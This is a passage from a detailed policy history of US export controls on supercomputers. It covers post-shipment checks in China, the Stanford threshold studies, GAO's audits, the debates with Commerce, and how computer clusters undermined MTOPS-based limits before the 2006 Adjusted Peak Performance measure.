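- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

The six-month limit was especially damaging because a buyer could use the computer as declared for six months, show it to inspectors, and then move it or use it for something else without further inspection.

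The arrangement also left out most of the computers that companies had already shipped. It did not cover the 105 that went to China between the signing of the act and June 1998. Checks under the arrangement required a Chinese end-user certificate, but US rules did not yet require one, and companies shipped another 82 computers without it after June 1998. For shipments after 11 February 1999, Commerce required a certificate for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The Chinese office that issued the certificates reportedly had a staff of five.

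Access did improve. The Bureau of Export Administration's *U.S. Completes 100th End-Use Check in China* (October 2000) described the checks as visits by the bureau's own representative, which suggests that China was applying its terms less strictly. Most of the checks were on high-performance computers, but even if all 100 had been, they would have covered only about 15 percent of the 664 computers that companies exported to China in the first two years.

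Governments other than China's also objected to American inspectors. Britain, France and Germany carried out the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. India had also denied access to some sites, but in May 2003 it let Commerce Department agents into every facility they asked to see. At that time, China was still limiting the number of checks each year.

### The Cox Committee and stronger verification

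*Technology Transfer to China* (Smith, McLoughlin and Boesman, 1999) summarises the House committee investigation under Christopher Cox, which examined computer exports as part of a wider inquiry into technology transfer to China. The committee called the 1998 arrangement wholly inadequate and objected that even a successful visit would confirm only where a computer was. It also noted that China's resistance had done it little harm, since American companies had sold it more computers every year.

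One proposal it considered was an electronic tag, from a 1996 study by the research organisation RAND. The tag would work out its position by satellite and report it to the United States, and some versions could also report what the equipment was doing. RAND warned that every seller would have to use the tags, because buyers would otherwise choose untagged products. It also thought tagging should never be the only form of oversight.

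The committee described several safeguards that developers had been working on in 1994 for the computer itself:

- A modified operating system would run only programs that someone had approved in advance, which would suit a weather centre or a bank.
- A sealed recorder, like an aircraft's black box, would keep a permanent record of activity.
- "Meltdown" software would stop the computer unless the manufacturer updated it at fixed times.
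- Auditing software would search large activity logs for the few events that deserved an expert's attention.

These ideas addressed the weaknesses of inspection visits. A permanent record would have covered the months between visits, and meltdown software would have let the manufacturer stop the machine, which it could not do under safeguard plans. But nobody had shown that any of these ideas was cheap, able to detect most misuse, and hard for a determined owner to defeat. The committee expressed little optimism that manufacturers would soon adopt them widely.

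Some members of Congress preferred to use exports as leverage. In 1999 Representative Duncan Hunter introduced the *Supercomputer Post-shipment Verification Act of 1999* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1999), which would have barred sales to certain countries until the government had fulfilled parts of the 1997 law. By 2001, however, bills in both houses would have repealed the notification and visit requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

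### Commerce's defence

Commerce told GAO that the compulsory visits took agents away from investigations and other preventive work. It considered requests to visit Chinese computers not covered by the arrangement futile, and pointed out that it had checked 103 of about 200 computers elsewhere. It also said that the visits would soon become impossible because computers were getting faster and cheaper.

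GAO was not convinced, since Commerce could not name any check on other goods that it had missed because of the computer visits and had no analysis of when the task would become impossible. But Commerce was right about the trend. When the administration raised the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000, the visit requirement stayed at 2,000 MTOPS. A server with two Pentium III processors of the kind on sale in 1999 would already have exceeded that, and it made little sense to treat every such server as a supercomputer.

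In *High Performance Computers*, its 1998 account of the controls, Commerce conceded that they were becoming less likely to achieve their purpose but maintained that very large machines could still be controlled. That would have been a good argument for fewer, more thorough visits to the fastest computers, but it does not explain why Commerce had stopped reading the logs that buyers had agreed to keep.

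In 2004 Commerce argued instead that GAO was exaggerating the role of visits in enforcing licence conditions. GAO replied by quoting Commerce's own guidance, which called the visits the first line of defence against illegal transfers after export. Commerce officials also said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a visit. By then, 81 unfavourable checks worldwide had put 53 companies on a watch list for closer scrutiny. The list was secret, so it could not warn other exporters or deter other buyers.

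### The data that would have shown deterrence

Inspectors went where governments let them in and where their trips took them, so the 104 computers were not a random sample. Nobody knew how often a visit would expose misuse, either. If the sample had been random and inspectors would have noticed any misuse, finding none would have made it unlikely that more than about 3 percent of buyers were cheating. With the same random sample, if visits exposed only one in ten cases of misuse, finding none would have been compatible with cheating by as many as 28 percent.

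Commerce could have tested these inspections in the United States. Specialists from a weapons laboratory could have run a disguised weapons program on an American computer, kept the usual logs, and asked inspectors to work out what the computer had been doing. Repeated trials, some with harmless programs, would have shown how reliable a favourable result was and whether training or access to logs made it more reliable.

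To find out whether safeguards changed buyers' behaviour, Commerce would also have needed to make unannounced visits to random samples of similar buyers with and without a safeguard plan. A rougher comparison was possible between countries, because before June 1998 a buyer in Russia could expect an American inspector, while a buyer in China could be confident that none would come. But inspectors could not measure misuse in China while it kept them out, so this comparison would have depended on intelligence about how buyers used the computers.

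The 79 applications that Commerce returned without action may contain some of the best evidence of deterrence. Commerce had often asked for more information about a buyer or its remote users and received no answer within 30 days. In other cases the buyer cancelled the order or changed the stated use, or the exporter substituted a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither a notice nor a visit. Any of these could have happened because the buyer had something to hide or simply because it was impatient. Commerce had no system for tracking which applications were resubmitted, and relied on exporters to say so or on its licensing officers to remember.

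## Studies that set the thresholds and the audits that disputed them

Safeguard plans, advance notices and inspections applied only to computers above certain thresholds, so their value depended on whether officials had set the thresholds correctly. Officials relied mainly on *Building on the Basics*, the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues, to set the 1996 thresholds. GAO challenged the study in 1998 and later challenged further increases in the thresholds. Much of the argument was about whether a government setting thresholds should begin with the military uses it fears or with the computers it can control.

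### Three premises and two bounds

Goodman and colleagues had about three months for their research, from late April to late July 1995. They wanted a method that other people could check and repeat, because earlier thresholds had come out of long arguments between industry and the agencies. They began with three premises that had to hold if export controls on computers were to make sense:

- Some problems of great importance to national security require very fast computers, because slower ones cannot solve them or can solve them only badly.
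- Some countries that worry the United States have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
- The computers have features that allow governments to control them.

Controls would be pointless if there were no important military problems or no capable adversaries, and they would fail if the machines could not be controlled. The authors thought all three conditions had been met during the Cold War and were still met in 1995, though less strongly. They studied the military problems and the machines in detail but left most of the judgement about adversaries to intelligence agencies and foreign policy officials.

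They then used the premises to work out a range of acceptable thresholds. The lower bound was the rating of the fastest computer that a determined buyer could get despite the controls, since a lower threshold would burden exporters without stopping anyone. The upper bound was the rating required for the least demanding military task that such a buyer still could not perform, because a higher threshold would allow the export of computers that could perform it. Uncontrollable computers were getting faster every year, so the lower bound would rise past the requirements of one military task after another. If it ever passed all of them, no threshold would be justified.

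### Which computers governments could still control

To find the lower bound, the authors compared the fastest computers that Russia, China and India could build with the fastest Western computers that governments could not keep track of. Some of the three countries' machines had once been faster, but by 1995 American workstations with several processors had overtaken most if not all of them. American products therefore set the limit on what the export controls could achieve.

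The Silicon Graphics Power Challenge, the family to which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computer belonged, illustrates the problem. In 1994 a two-processor version cost $128,000, which many university departments could afford, and a version with the maximum of 18 cost $1.2 million. The owner of a small version could add processors without the company's help. Silicon Graphics had installed several thousand computers of the broader Challenge series, many through other firms. It was confident that it knew where nearly all of them were, but it could not know how many processors each one now contained. Goodman and colleagues treated the Challenge series and Cray's CS6400 as the fastest uncontrollable computers of mid-1995, which put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

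They assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once many buyers owned one and a second-hand market had developed. This made short-term forecasts fairly easy, since the computers that would escape control in 1997 were already coming onto the market. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. They admitted that two years might be too long, because workstation makers often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's sales in that time, and some models might be uncontrollable after one year.

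The authors considered a computer uncontrollable if government and industry could not track it at a "tolerable cost". They treated controllability as a matter of degree and acknowledged that people would disagree about what was tolerable. They mostly left clusters out of the calculation.

### What military work required

For the upper bound, the authors collected information on about 700 Defense Department applications, mostly from databases of the computers that military researchers were using or hoped to get. For far fewer projects, they were able to ask engineers for the least powerful computer that would suffice. The engineers were not used to this question, since they nearly always wanted something faster, and their answers were partly subjective.

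Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-MTOPS IBM mainframe, but its senior computer scientists estimated that a 0.8-MTOPS VAX minicomputer would have been barely enough. A threshold based on the computer Lockheed used, rather than the minimum it needed, would have been more than 200 times too high to protect that design work.

The Stanford group repeated the exercise in its 1998 study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. The table combines examples from both studies. The 1998 figures are the ones GAO later reproduced. They describe computers that supported the work, which may be faster than the work required.

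| Rating (MTOPS) | Military work | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Designing the F-117A | 1995 |
| Below 1,500 | Designing a first-generation nuclear weapon | 1995 |
| 1,500 or more, with data from nuclear tests | Designing more advanced nuclear weapons | 1995 |
| About 3,500 | Designing a candidate for a new strike aircraft | 1995 |
| 4,000–6,000 | Strike aircraft design; sensors that find submarines by means other than sound | 1998 |
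| 7,000–10,000 | Developing acoustic sensors; processing radar images; infrared detection from ships | 1995 |
| 8,000–9,000 | Modelling the shallow sea floor for submarine design | 1998 |
| 10,000–15,000 | Military weather forecasts; processing data on unmanned aircraft; simulating nuclear explosions from test data | 1995 |
| 15,500–17,500 | Modelling turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions | 1998 |
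| 20,000–22,000 | Modelling the effect of blasts on underground structures; advanced aircraft design | 1998 |

In 1995 much of the research and design work required less than 1,000 MTOPS, so the authors thought export controls could not restrict it. Above the lower bound they found two clusters of tasks, one starting near 7,000 MTOPS and the other near 10,000. Many of these tasks directly supported military operations. For example, a workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global weather forecast with a 120-kilometre grid, but the 45-kilometre forecasts that commanders wanted required more than 10,000 MTOPS.

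Adversaries would find it hard to do some of this work with many small computers. On a radar aircraft, for example, space and electrical power are limited, equipment has to survive vibration, and the crew needs results immediately. By contrast, the authors thought that about two-thirds of the research and development programmes they had examined could manage with linked computers whose export nobody could control.

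They acknowledged that they had not had time for a full review of military applications and that their estimates came from American experience. Russian or Chinese scientists who had worked for years with poor computers might have found ways to do the same calculations with less computing power. The upper bound could therefore be too high for the people the controls were meant to stop.

### How the 1996 levels followed

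The authors offered the government four ranges. A threshold between 4,200 and 5,000 MTOPS would control everything that could be controlled but would soon be out of date. One between 5,000 and 7,000 would last through 1996 and give up control of very few additional military applications. They saw little reason to go higher, since a threshold between 7,000 and 10,000 would release computers for sonar and radar work. A threshold above 10,000 would also release computers for military weather forecasting and nuclear simulation, causing significant harm to security that they considered unnecessary for the time being.

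Two of the 1996 thresholds match this analysis closely. The Tier 3 civilian threshold of 7,000 MTOPS was at the bottom of the lower cluster and near the level the authors expected to become uncontrollable in 1997. The Tier 2 threshold of 10,000 MTOPS was at the start of the higher cluster.

The study did not support the 2,000 MTOPS threshold for military buyers in Tier 3, which was less than half the level the study described as already uncontrollable. Officials told GAO that the agencies had chosen the threshold to be conservative, but they had no documents explaining the choice and no minutes of the meetings. There was a reasonable case for a low threshold. Goodman and colleagues had suggested that one near the lower bound could usefully trigger closer review of individual sales, and officials may have had something similar in mind.

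The new levels reduced the number of sales that officials reviewed. Licence applications for high-performance computers fell from 459 in 1995 to 125 in 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42.

### GAO's objections in 1998

Harold Johnson presented GAO's findings to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 1998, in a hearing published by the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. He said Goodman and colleagues had too little evidence to call computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable, and no firm figures for how many computers of each speed were in use or what it would cost to track them. His colleague Jeffrey Phillips added that the authors had admitted they did not fully meet their own definition.

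Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, asked whether defining a computer as uncontrollable whenever nobody was willing to pay for control meant that the government could make any computer uncontrollable by refusing to spend the money. Johnson agreed that one could interpret the definition that way.

The lack of evidence casts more doubt on the exact figure than on its approximate size. GAO did not propose another lower bound, and Johnson thought computers below 2,000 MTOPS were probably widely available. But the gap between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS was important because about 85 percent of the high-performance computers that American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997 fell within it.

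GAO also found that nobody had analysed what particular countries could do with the computers. The government had asked the Stanford group to assess this, but Goodman said the government had not given them enough information. The Defense Department insisted that it had considered the risks. When GAO asked for evidence, officials produced a general ranking of countries by their weapons proliferation and material on how the United States used its own computers. The National Security Council declined to meet the auditors. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how other countries could use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, but the officials who wrote the policy had not used it.

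GAO's strongest objection was that officials had no analysis showing whether 7,000 MTOPS of computing would be dangerous in China's hands, merely convenient, or more than its engineers could exploit. GAO recommended that the Defense Department do one. The department replied that it didn't need to because it had already "considered" national security, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

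### Whether foreign rivals were taking sales

Johnson found almost no evidence that strict American controls would give business to foreign companies, as officials and computer companies had long argued. Of the three Japanese companies that competed with American manufacturers worldwide, two said they had sold no high-performance computers to Tier 3. The third, Fujitsu, reported some sales only by region, so GAO could not tell whether any of those had gone to Tier 3. A German company had made a few Tier 3 sales above 2,000 MTOPS, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. American companies said they had lost no Tier 3 sales to any of these rivals and competed mostly with one another.

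Buyers in Tier 3 could not easily build their own equivalents either. GAO put China's Galaxy and Dawning computers at around 2,500 MTOPS, and American officials had not confirmed China's claim that its newest Galaxy reached 13,000. Energy Department officials believed India's Param could reach about 2,000, but India had not let them test it. One of these officials said Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000.

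GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American suppliers, because Japan and Germany had export controls similar to America's. This convincingly describes the market in 1998, but it is weaker evidence that stricter controls would have been harmless. American companies could then sell most of these computers to civilian buyers without a licence, so they were unlikely to lose many sales because of the controls. Stricter controls might have led more buyers to build their own machines, as India did when it built the Param while waiting for permission to buy a Cray.

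### Reinsch's reply

William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary, told the same hearing that GAO had asked the wrong question. He agreed that foreign companies did not make enough comparable computers to defeat American controls, but he thought GAO should have asked whether a foreign weapons laboratory could get an American computer. A laboratory might need only five or ten, and it could buy them second-hand, upgrade smaller ones or assemble them from chips.

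Reinsch told the senators that manufacturers were producing chips of about 500 MTOPS by the million and chips of 1,800 MTOPS by the tens of thousands. He had brought a new IBM chip, smaller than a fingernail, that would rate well over 2,000. He said companies had sold thousands of computers of between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand of between 5,000 and 10,000, and some hundreds of faster ones. His staff had searched the internet and found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering used computers, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. He did not think the United States could stop a well-funded weapons organisation from secretly obtaining a computer much below 10,000 MTOPS.

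He argued that these developments had proved the 1995 study right. His sales figures broadly support its forecast. By 1998, sales of computers above 5,000 MTOPS had reached a few thousand. Companies begin to lose track of a single model at that volume, but these sales were spread across many models. Sales figures alone also cannot show that a weapons laboratory in a country denied these computers could get one. Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16 had obtained theirs from companies and distributors that sold without the necessary licences, and better screening of buyers might have prevented those sales.

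Cochran suspected that the argument was circular. He asked whether fast computers could be widely available abroad if American companies dominated overseas sales, unless the United States chose not to control them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had similarly told Johnson that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Reinsch answered that Washington could avoid this only by controlling exports even to its closest allies.

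He was probably right about the allies. Exporters could ship computers to Tier 1 countries without a licence, and foreign officials told GAO that they did not enforce American rules on the resale of unlicensed computers. GAO could not find out whether anyone had improperly passed such computers on. Officials had shown that Tier 3 buyers could get computers this way, but neither they nor GAO knew how often it happened.

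Reinsch also played down the importance of computers for weapons. He said the United States had designed the tanks, aircraft, missiles and ships in its arsenal with computers below 1,000 MTOPS, and that test data, manufacturing skill and experience mattered more. GAO objected that the Defense Department listed high-performance computing as a critical military technology. Reinsch replied that a technology can help with a task without being a "choke point", meaning something essential to a weapons programme. The distinction is sensible, but officials still need to estimate how much the computers would help.

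Reinsch admitted that the government had first asked which computers it could control and only then considered the security consequences, which was the opposite of the order GAO wanted. He thought there was little point in studying the dangers of sales that nobody could stop. He said the Pentagon also wanted American companies to earn money abroad because they would spend it on research that produced better computers for American forces.

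His order of work was defensible for choosing a threshold, but Congress also needed the security analysis to decide how much to spend on control. A government might pay to track several thousand computers if they would greatly improve Chinese warheads, but not if they would only save Chinese engineers a few weeks. The "tolerable cost" in the Stanford definition therefore depends on an estimate of the harm.

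### The Energy Department's study and the Stanford follow-up

The Energy Department completed an analysis of this kind for nuclear weapons in June 1998, more than two years after the new rules took effect. According to Johnson, it found that the benefit of a fast computer depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on the buyer's test data. The computers could help China most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. Russia would gain less because of its extensive testing experience, although simulations could increase its confidence in its stockpile. India and Pakistan could make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS because of their May 1998 tests.

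Senator Fred Thompson found it "amazing" that American companies had sold China and India computers in this range without individual licences. Johnson told him that all 77 recent exports to China and all 19 to India rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. The Academy's 6,000-MTOPS Power Challenge does not fit these figures, possibly because Silicon Graphics had failed to report it. The senator's concern was reasonable, but most of these computers were in the range that Goodman and colleagues considered uncontrollable. The Energy Department had shown that some exports could be harmful, but not that a licence requirement would keep the computers away from weapons designers.

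Stanford's 1998 follow-up was less confident than the original, concluding that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". The researchers easily found military uses for fast computers but had difficulty finding ones that strongly satisfied all three premises at once: the work had to be extremely important, a country of concern had to be likely to pursue it, and losing controllable computers had to set that country back severely. As in 1995, the government had told them little about which countries could use the computers for which purposes.

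Both Stanford studies inferred controllability from prices, sales and the design of the machines rather than measuring it directly. Officials could have checked this inference against what happened in countries that were refused computers, but nobody published such a comparison. Between November 1997 and August 1999, for example, the United States approved no exports above 2,000 MTOPS to Pakistan. If intelligence agencies had found many such computers there anyway, that would have been strong evidence for Reinsch's view. A thorough search that found none would have meant that the lower bound was probably too pessimistic.

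### "Widely available" and "uncontrollable"

Goodman and colleagues had recommended reviewing the threshold at least once a year. They forecast that the civilian threshold of 7,000 MTOPS would become obsolete in 1997, but the administration left it in place until July 1999. By then the 1997 law required the president to justify any increase in a report to Congress. The report had to cover the foreign availability of the faster computers, their military uses and the effect of those uses on American security.

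GAO found that the July 1999 report covered the first two subjects but not the effect on security. The administration argued instead that a strong American computer industry was itself vital to security, but it did not show that licences were seriously damaging that industry. Only 6 percent of American high-performance computer exports had gone to Tier 3 between January 1996 and September 1997.

The administration conceded that computers of every speed had military uses and that it would have needed to control those in the new range if they had not been so widely available. The case for the increase therefore rested on the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which neither the report nor the regulations defined. Officials referred GAO to the Stanford studies, which listed factors such as size, price and the number of computers sold, but did not specify how many sales would make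 a computer uncontrollable.

Officials told GAO that they had based the 12,300 MTOPS threshold for civilian buyers on the expected performance of a computer with eight Intel processors, using a chip due in mid-2000. Intel estimated that computer's performance at 12,251 MTOPS. The administration said that customers could expand such computers without the seller's help, but three of the largest manufacturers told GAO that the processors needed modifications that only the company could make.

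The Defense Department said that companies would produce millions of computers with four and eight processors. An industry forecast the department had used projected sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor computers and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor ones. GAO was right that the department had exaggerated. But even 100,000 computers would be far more than manufacturers had told the Stanford group they could track, so the lower forecast still supported the department's main point.

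GAO had a stronger case on timing. Under the Stanford method, a computer launched in mid-2000 would become uncontrollable in 2001 at the earliest and more likely in 2002. The administration raised the threshold to accommodate that computer a year before its launch. It could have defended a similar threshold by citing Goodman and colleagues' forecast that the lower bound would pass 16,000 MTOPS by the end of the decade. By relying on a future product instead, it removed the waiting period that had tied the threshold to computers people already owned.

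GAO asked Commerce to define its terms. Commerce answered that the terms required judgement and said it would explore the usefulness of definitions when Congress renewed the export control law. In 1998, GAO had earlier asked Commerce to consider licensing computers according to the highest speed they could be upgraded to, or requiring manufacturers to alter computers for Tier 3 so that buyers could not upgrade them too far. According to GAO, Commerce and Defense studied a few alternatives to the MTOPS measure but did not study either of these proposals.

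The George W. Bush administration made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale in 2002. It raised the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS based on a forecast that 32-processor servers would be widely available, but GAO found that the forecast had not come true. Under the Stanford method, officials would have had to wait until such servers had been on sale for a year or two and could be counted.

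## How linked ordinary computers undid the threshold

Officials set the thresholds for single computers, but a buyer could link several into a cluster and use them as one. US military researchers had done this since the 1960s, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, and commercial users began doing so in the 1990s. By 2000, clusters built from freely sold parts had reached about two and a half times the performance rating at which exporting a computer to Russia or China required an individual licence.

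### How a cluster divides a problem

A cluster consists of complete computers, each with its own processors, memory and operating system, joined by a network. A programmer decides which part of the problem each computer works on. In a weather forecast, each might take one block of the atmosphere and calculate how the wind, pressure and temperature there change over the next few minutes. It then exchanges the values at the block's edges with the computers that hold the neighbouring blocks, because it needs their values to calculate the next few minutes. The computers repeat this until the end of the forecast, and at every step the faster ones wait for the slowest.

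How well linked computers work together depends on how much each can calculate between messages. Trying every key to a cipher is an easy case because the computers need nothing from each other. For *Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements*, Games (2001) interviewed American military and intelligence users of fast computers in ten fields. Designers of stealth aircraft were among the best off. Much of their work was solving large sets of equations, and their programs reached 70 to 80 percent of a machine's theoretical speed even on ordinary processors.

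Other programs were hard to divide among processors. Some simulations of moving air or water use an irregular grid that changes during the run, and a single processor may have to redraw the grid while the others wait. Simulations of structures breaking into many small pieces were also hard to divide.

Tight deadlines made clusters less useful. Researchers often enlarge a problem to suit a larger cluster, for instance by using a finer grid, which keeps every computer busy between messages. If the problem stays the same size, adding computers gives each one less to calculate but not much less to communicate. One group that Games interviewed could predict the spread of a poisonous cloud within the ten hours allowed for military planning. More processors would not necessarily have made the prediction much faster, so the group's programs would have been little help during an actual attack.

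### Three computers below the threshold

Under a rule in the Federal Register (2000), companies could export computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries without an individual licence. That autumn officials expected a four-processor computer of about 24,000 MTOPS to go on sale. If a civilian institute in China had bought three and linked them over an ordinary local network, their ratings would have added up to 72,000 MTOPS, but the rules would have treated them as three separate computers. The exporter would not have needed an individual licence for any of them, although until late February 2001 it would have had to give Commerce advance notice of the sales.

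The institute would not get 72,000 MTOPS of useful work, because the computers would spend some of their time distributing tasks and exchanging results. Engineers measure this loss by parallel efficiency, the speedup divided by the number of computers. The table assumes three programs that would each take 30 hours on one of the computers.

| Program | Time on three computers | Gain in speed | Parallel efficiency | Equivalent single computer of the same type |
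|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no communication | 10 hours | 3.0 times | 100% | 72,000 MTOPS |
| Divides well | 12.5 hours | 2.4 times | 80% | 57,600 MTOPS |
| Divides badly | 25 hours | 1.2 times | 40% | 28,800 MTOPS |

Even the program that divides badly would run slightly faster on the linked computers than on a single computer at the threshold. Games found that efficiencies as high as 80 percent were common for large problems that divided neatly.

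The cluster does less well against a vector supercomputer, because ordinary processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. According to Games, many older scientific programs had run at about 50 percent of theoretical speed on vector machines, but often at 10 percent or less on machines with ordinary processors. At those rates, a vector machine rated at 28,000 MTOPS would sustain roughly 14,000. The three linked computers, at 10 percent of their theoretical speed and 80 percent parallel efficiency, would sustain about 5,800. The institute would need eight such computers to overtake the vector machine, assuming that efficiency did not fall as the cluster grew. For a program that divided well, the threshold therefore made the buyer spend more money and do more programming, but it did not prevent the work.

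### GAO's finding of December 2000

In a GAO report to the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Johnson concluded that the export controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines and could not stop countries from linking uncontrolled ones. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department had reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000. If the figure came from adding up the machines' ratings, a method GAO itself warned against, the clusters' useful speed was lower. But they could have lost more than half of the reported speed and still exceeded the 28,000 MTOPS threshold.

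Livermore's analysts reported that linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their price and that the necessary system software was widely available. The best of these clusters performed about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers then on sale. The analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

GAO interviewed officials from the Defense, Commerce, State and Energy departments, the Central Intelligence Agency and all three American nuclear weapons laboratories. It also spoke to Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Sun, and to the computer scientist responsible for the Top 500, a list of the world's fastest computers. The manufacturers had an obvious interest in weaker controls, so the agreement of the weapons laboratories, which had much less to gain, is more persuasive.

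The administration had reason to expect this. A classified government study had warned in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously weaken the controls by the turn of the century. Goodman and colleagues had concluded in 1995 that clusters made high-performance computing harder to control. A May 1998 Commerce press release, reproduced by Young (1998) in *HPC Report*, listed the networking of smaller systems among the challenges to export controls. The president's two reports to Congress in 2000 discussed clusters but did not mention that clusters had already passed the new thresholds. GAO thought that admitting this would have exposed the whole system of controls as ineffective.

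The auditors collected twelve ideas for replacing or supplementing the controls. They did not test any of them, but they recorded the difficulties experts raised.

| Idea | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Count processors instead of MTOPS | Experts did not agree on what a processor was, and the count would be no more accurate |
| Compare power use with speed and size | Equally fast computers could get different scores |
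| Run a standard test program | Results vary with the operating system, and designers could work around the test |
| Tie thresholds to products already selling in volume | Sales data might be unreliable and would not reflect security |
| License only computers fast enough for the Top 500 | GAO recorded no specific objection |
| Tag computers and monitor them remotely | Owners could tamper with the equipment, and it could not identify the application |
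| Rate each computer at the highest speed the buyer could upgrade it to | Buyers could still link computers or fit newer chips |
| Raise thresholds to the level that clusters reach | Critics saw no consistent way to choose the level |
| Control software | Much of it was free online, and owners already guarded the most sensitive programs |
| Control networking equipment | It was cheap, and factories around the world could make it |
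| Control computers by how quickly memory supplies the processors | The Defense Department was still studying the idea |
| Develop military countermeasures | A study that Congress had ordered did not have to cover unlicensed computers |

Only controls on networking equipment would have restricted clusters directly. Industry representatives thought such controls might work for the most advanced connections, because these were proprietary and buyers still depended on the manufacturer for support.

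The proposal to look at memory speed was meant instead to drop controls on ordinary processors and concentrate on traditional supercomputers. Experts thought about 300 of these were sold a year, which was within the range that manufacturers had told the Stanford group they could probably track.

GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts to compare the options, and Energy agreed. Commerce and Defense accepted most of the findings but replied that the administration was already studying the matter. They provided no evidence of a comprehensive study when GAO asked for it.

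### Clusters in India and China

GAO's report included a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India. A second Indian facility advertised clusters of workstations joined by commercially available connections. American companies needed a licence to sell to this facility because it was on the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that might divert goods to weapons programmes. The advertisement shows that such an organisation could build a cluster, but not how fast the cluster was or whether anyone used it for weapons.

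The evidence from China is broader but vague. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the Cox Committee found Chinese users linking slower American machines to get more computing power. The committee's report (1999) adds that China had assembled several high-performance computers from American chips, and that the latest of these computers might reach 10,000 MTOPS. That was well below the best clusters elsewhere, and the committee thought Chinese scientific software was even further behind. By 2006 the US government was citing Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

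GAO gave no Russian example. The closest case is the Chelyabinsk-70 laboratory, which could have linked its four Silicon Graphics computers, but nobody has shown publicly that it did. Officials at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, told GAO that the expertise to build clusters was available worldwide, including in China and India. They knew this partly because they were in contact with people there who were building clusters and working on similar technical problems.

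### Fast memory, software and skilled staff

The best argument for continued controls was code-breaking, which the Stanford group had dismissed as a justification in 1995. The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on DoD Supercomputing Needs* (2000) concluded that American code-breakers critically needed computers with extremely fast access to a very large shared memory. The two conclusions are compatible because trying every key takes little memory, while the task force was evidently concerned with methods that jump unpredictably around a large store of data. On a cluster, much of that data is in other computers' memory, so the processor has to wait for it to arrive over the network.

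The task force compared how many random changes to memory different machines could make each second. Clusters managed between 0.35 billion and 1 billion. Cray's T90 of 1995 managed 3.2 billion, but its SV1 of 1999 managed only 0.7 billion, which the best clusters could match. The government expected a much higher rate, 400 billion, from a vector machine that Cray was still developing.

The task force thought that, outside code-breaking, fewer security programs needed such machines than before, because programmers had rewritten their software for servers and clusters. Its main example was the Energy Department's program for maintaining American nuclear weapons without testing them. This considerably weakened the case for export controls, since nuclear weapons were the main reason for them.

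Games found, however, that weather and ocean forecasters had needed three years and substantial government money to rewrite their programs for machines with separate memories. One attempt to convert a model of ocean waves failed. A global weather model ran at 40 to 45 percent of theoretical speed on a six-processor Cray, but at only 10 to 15 percent on a 60-processor Silicon Graphics machine.

American forecasters had plenty of ordinary computers but seem to have suffered from lacking new vector machines. Games reports an assessment that European three-day typhoon forecasts were as accurate as American two-day ones. The Europeans could buy modern Japanese vector supercomputers, which gave them more computing power and left their scientists more time for meteorology. Other differences may have contributed, but the gap in accuracy is some evidence that a country restricted to ordinary processors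 would fall behind.

Clusters also needed skilled operators. The Los Alamos officials said that running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data without the manufacturer's software. Livermore's analysts doubted that this would hold back India or China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap. The Cox Committee had noted in 1999 that nobody had yet demonstrated how much time and effort adapting major defence programs to linked machines would take. A foreign laboratory with no old vector programs could avoid much of the conversion by writing for clusters from the start, but it would still need test data and people who understood the physics.

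Some officials concluded that the government should protect software instead of machines. Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001) describes a February 2001 Pentagon report, which found that by late 1999 buyers could easily get around the MTOPS controls. The report recommended abandoning the controls and protecting software written for national security. A commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, took a similar view. Washington Technology's *Study* (2002) quotes the center's president, John Hamre, who had defended the lower military threshold in 1999: "You can't develop a next-generation military fighter with commercial code."

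The proposal made sense for programs that only American agencies and their contractors had. But most of the officials and industry representatives GAO consulted thought the government already protected those programs and could not control ordinary commercial ones. The proposal also would not stop a capable foreign laboratory from writing its own programs.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The administration kept hardware controls. After the Defense and Energy departments compared machines in 2004, officials decided to concentrate on custom-built high-end computers, mainly vector supercomputers, along with clusters joined by proprietary hardware. Few suppliers made such machines, and officials considered them both controllable and especially valuable for national security.

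The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), replaced MTOPS for rating computers in April 2006. It covers only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. To calculate it, an exporter multiplies the number of these operations a processor can complete per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second, which gives the processor's rate R. The exporter then multiplies R by a weight W and adds up the results for all the processors:

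APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

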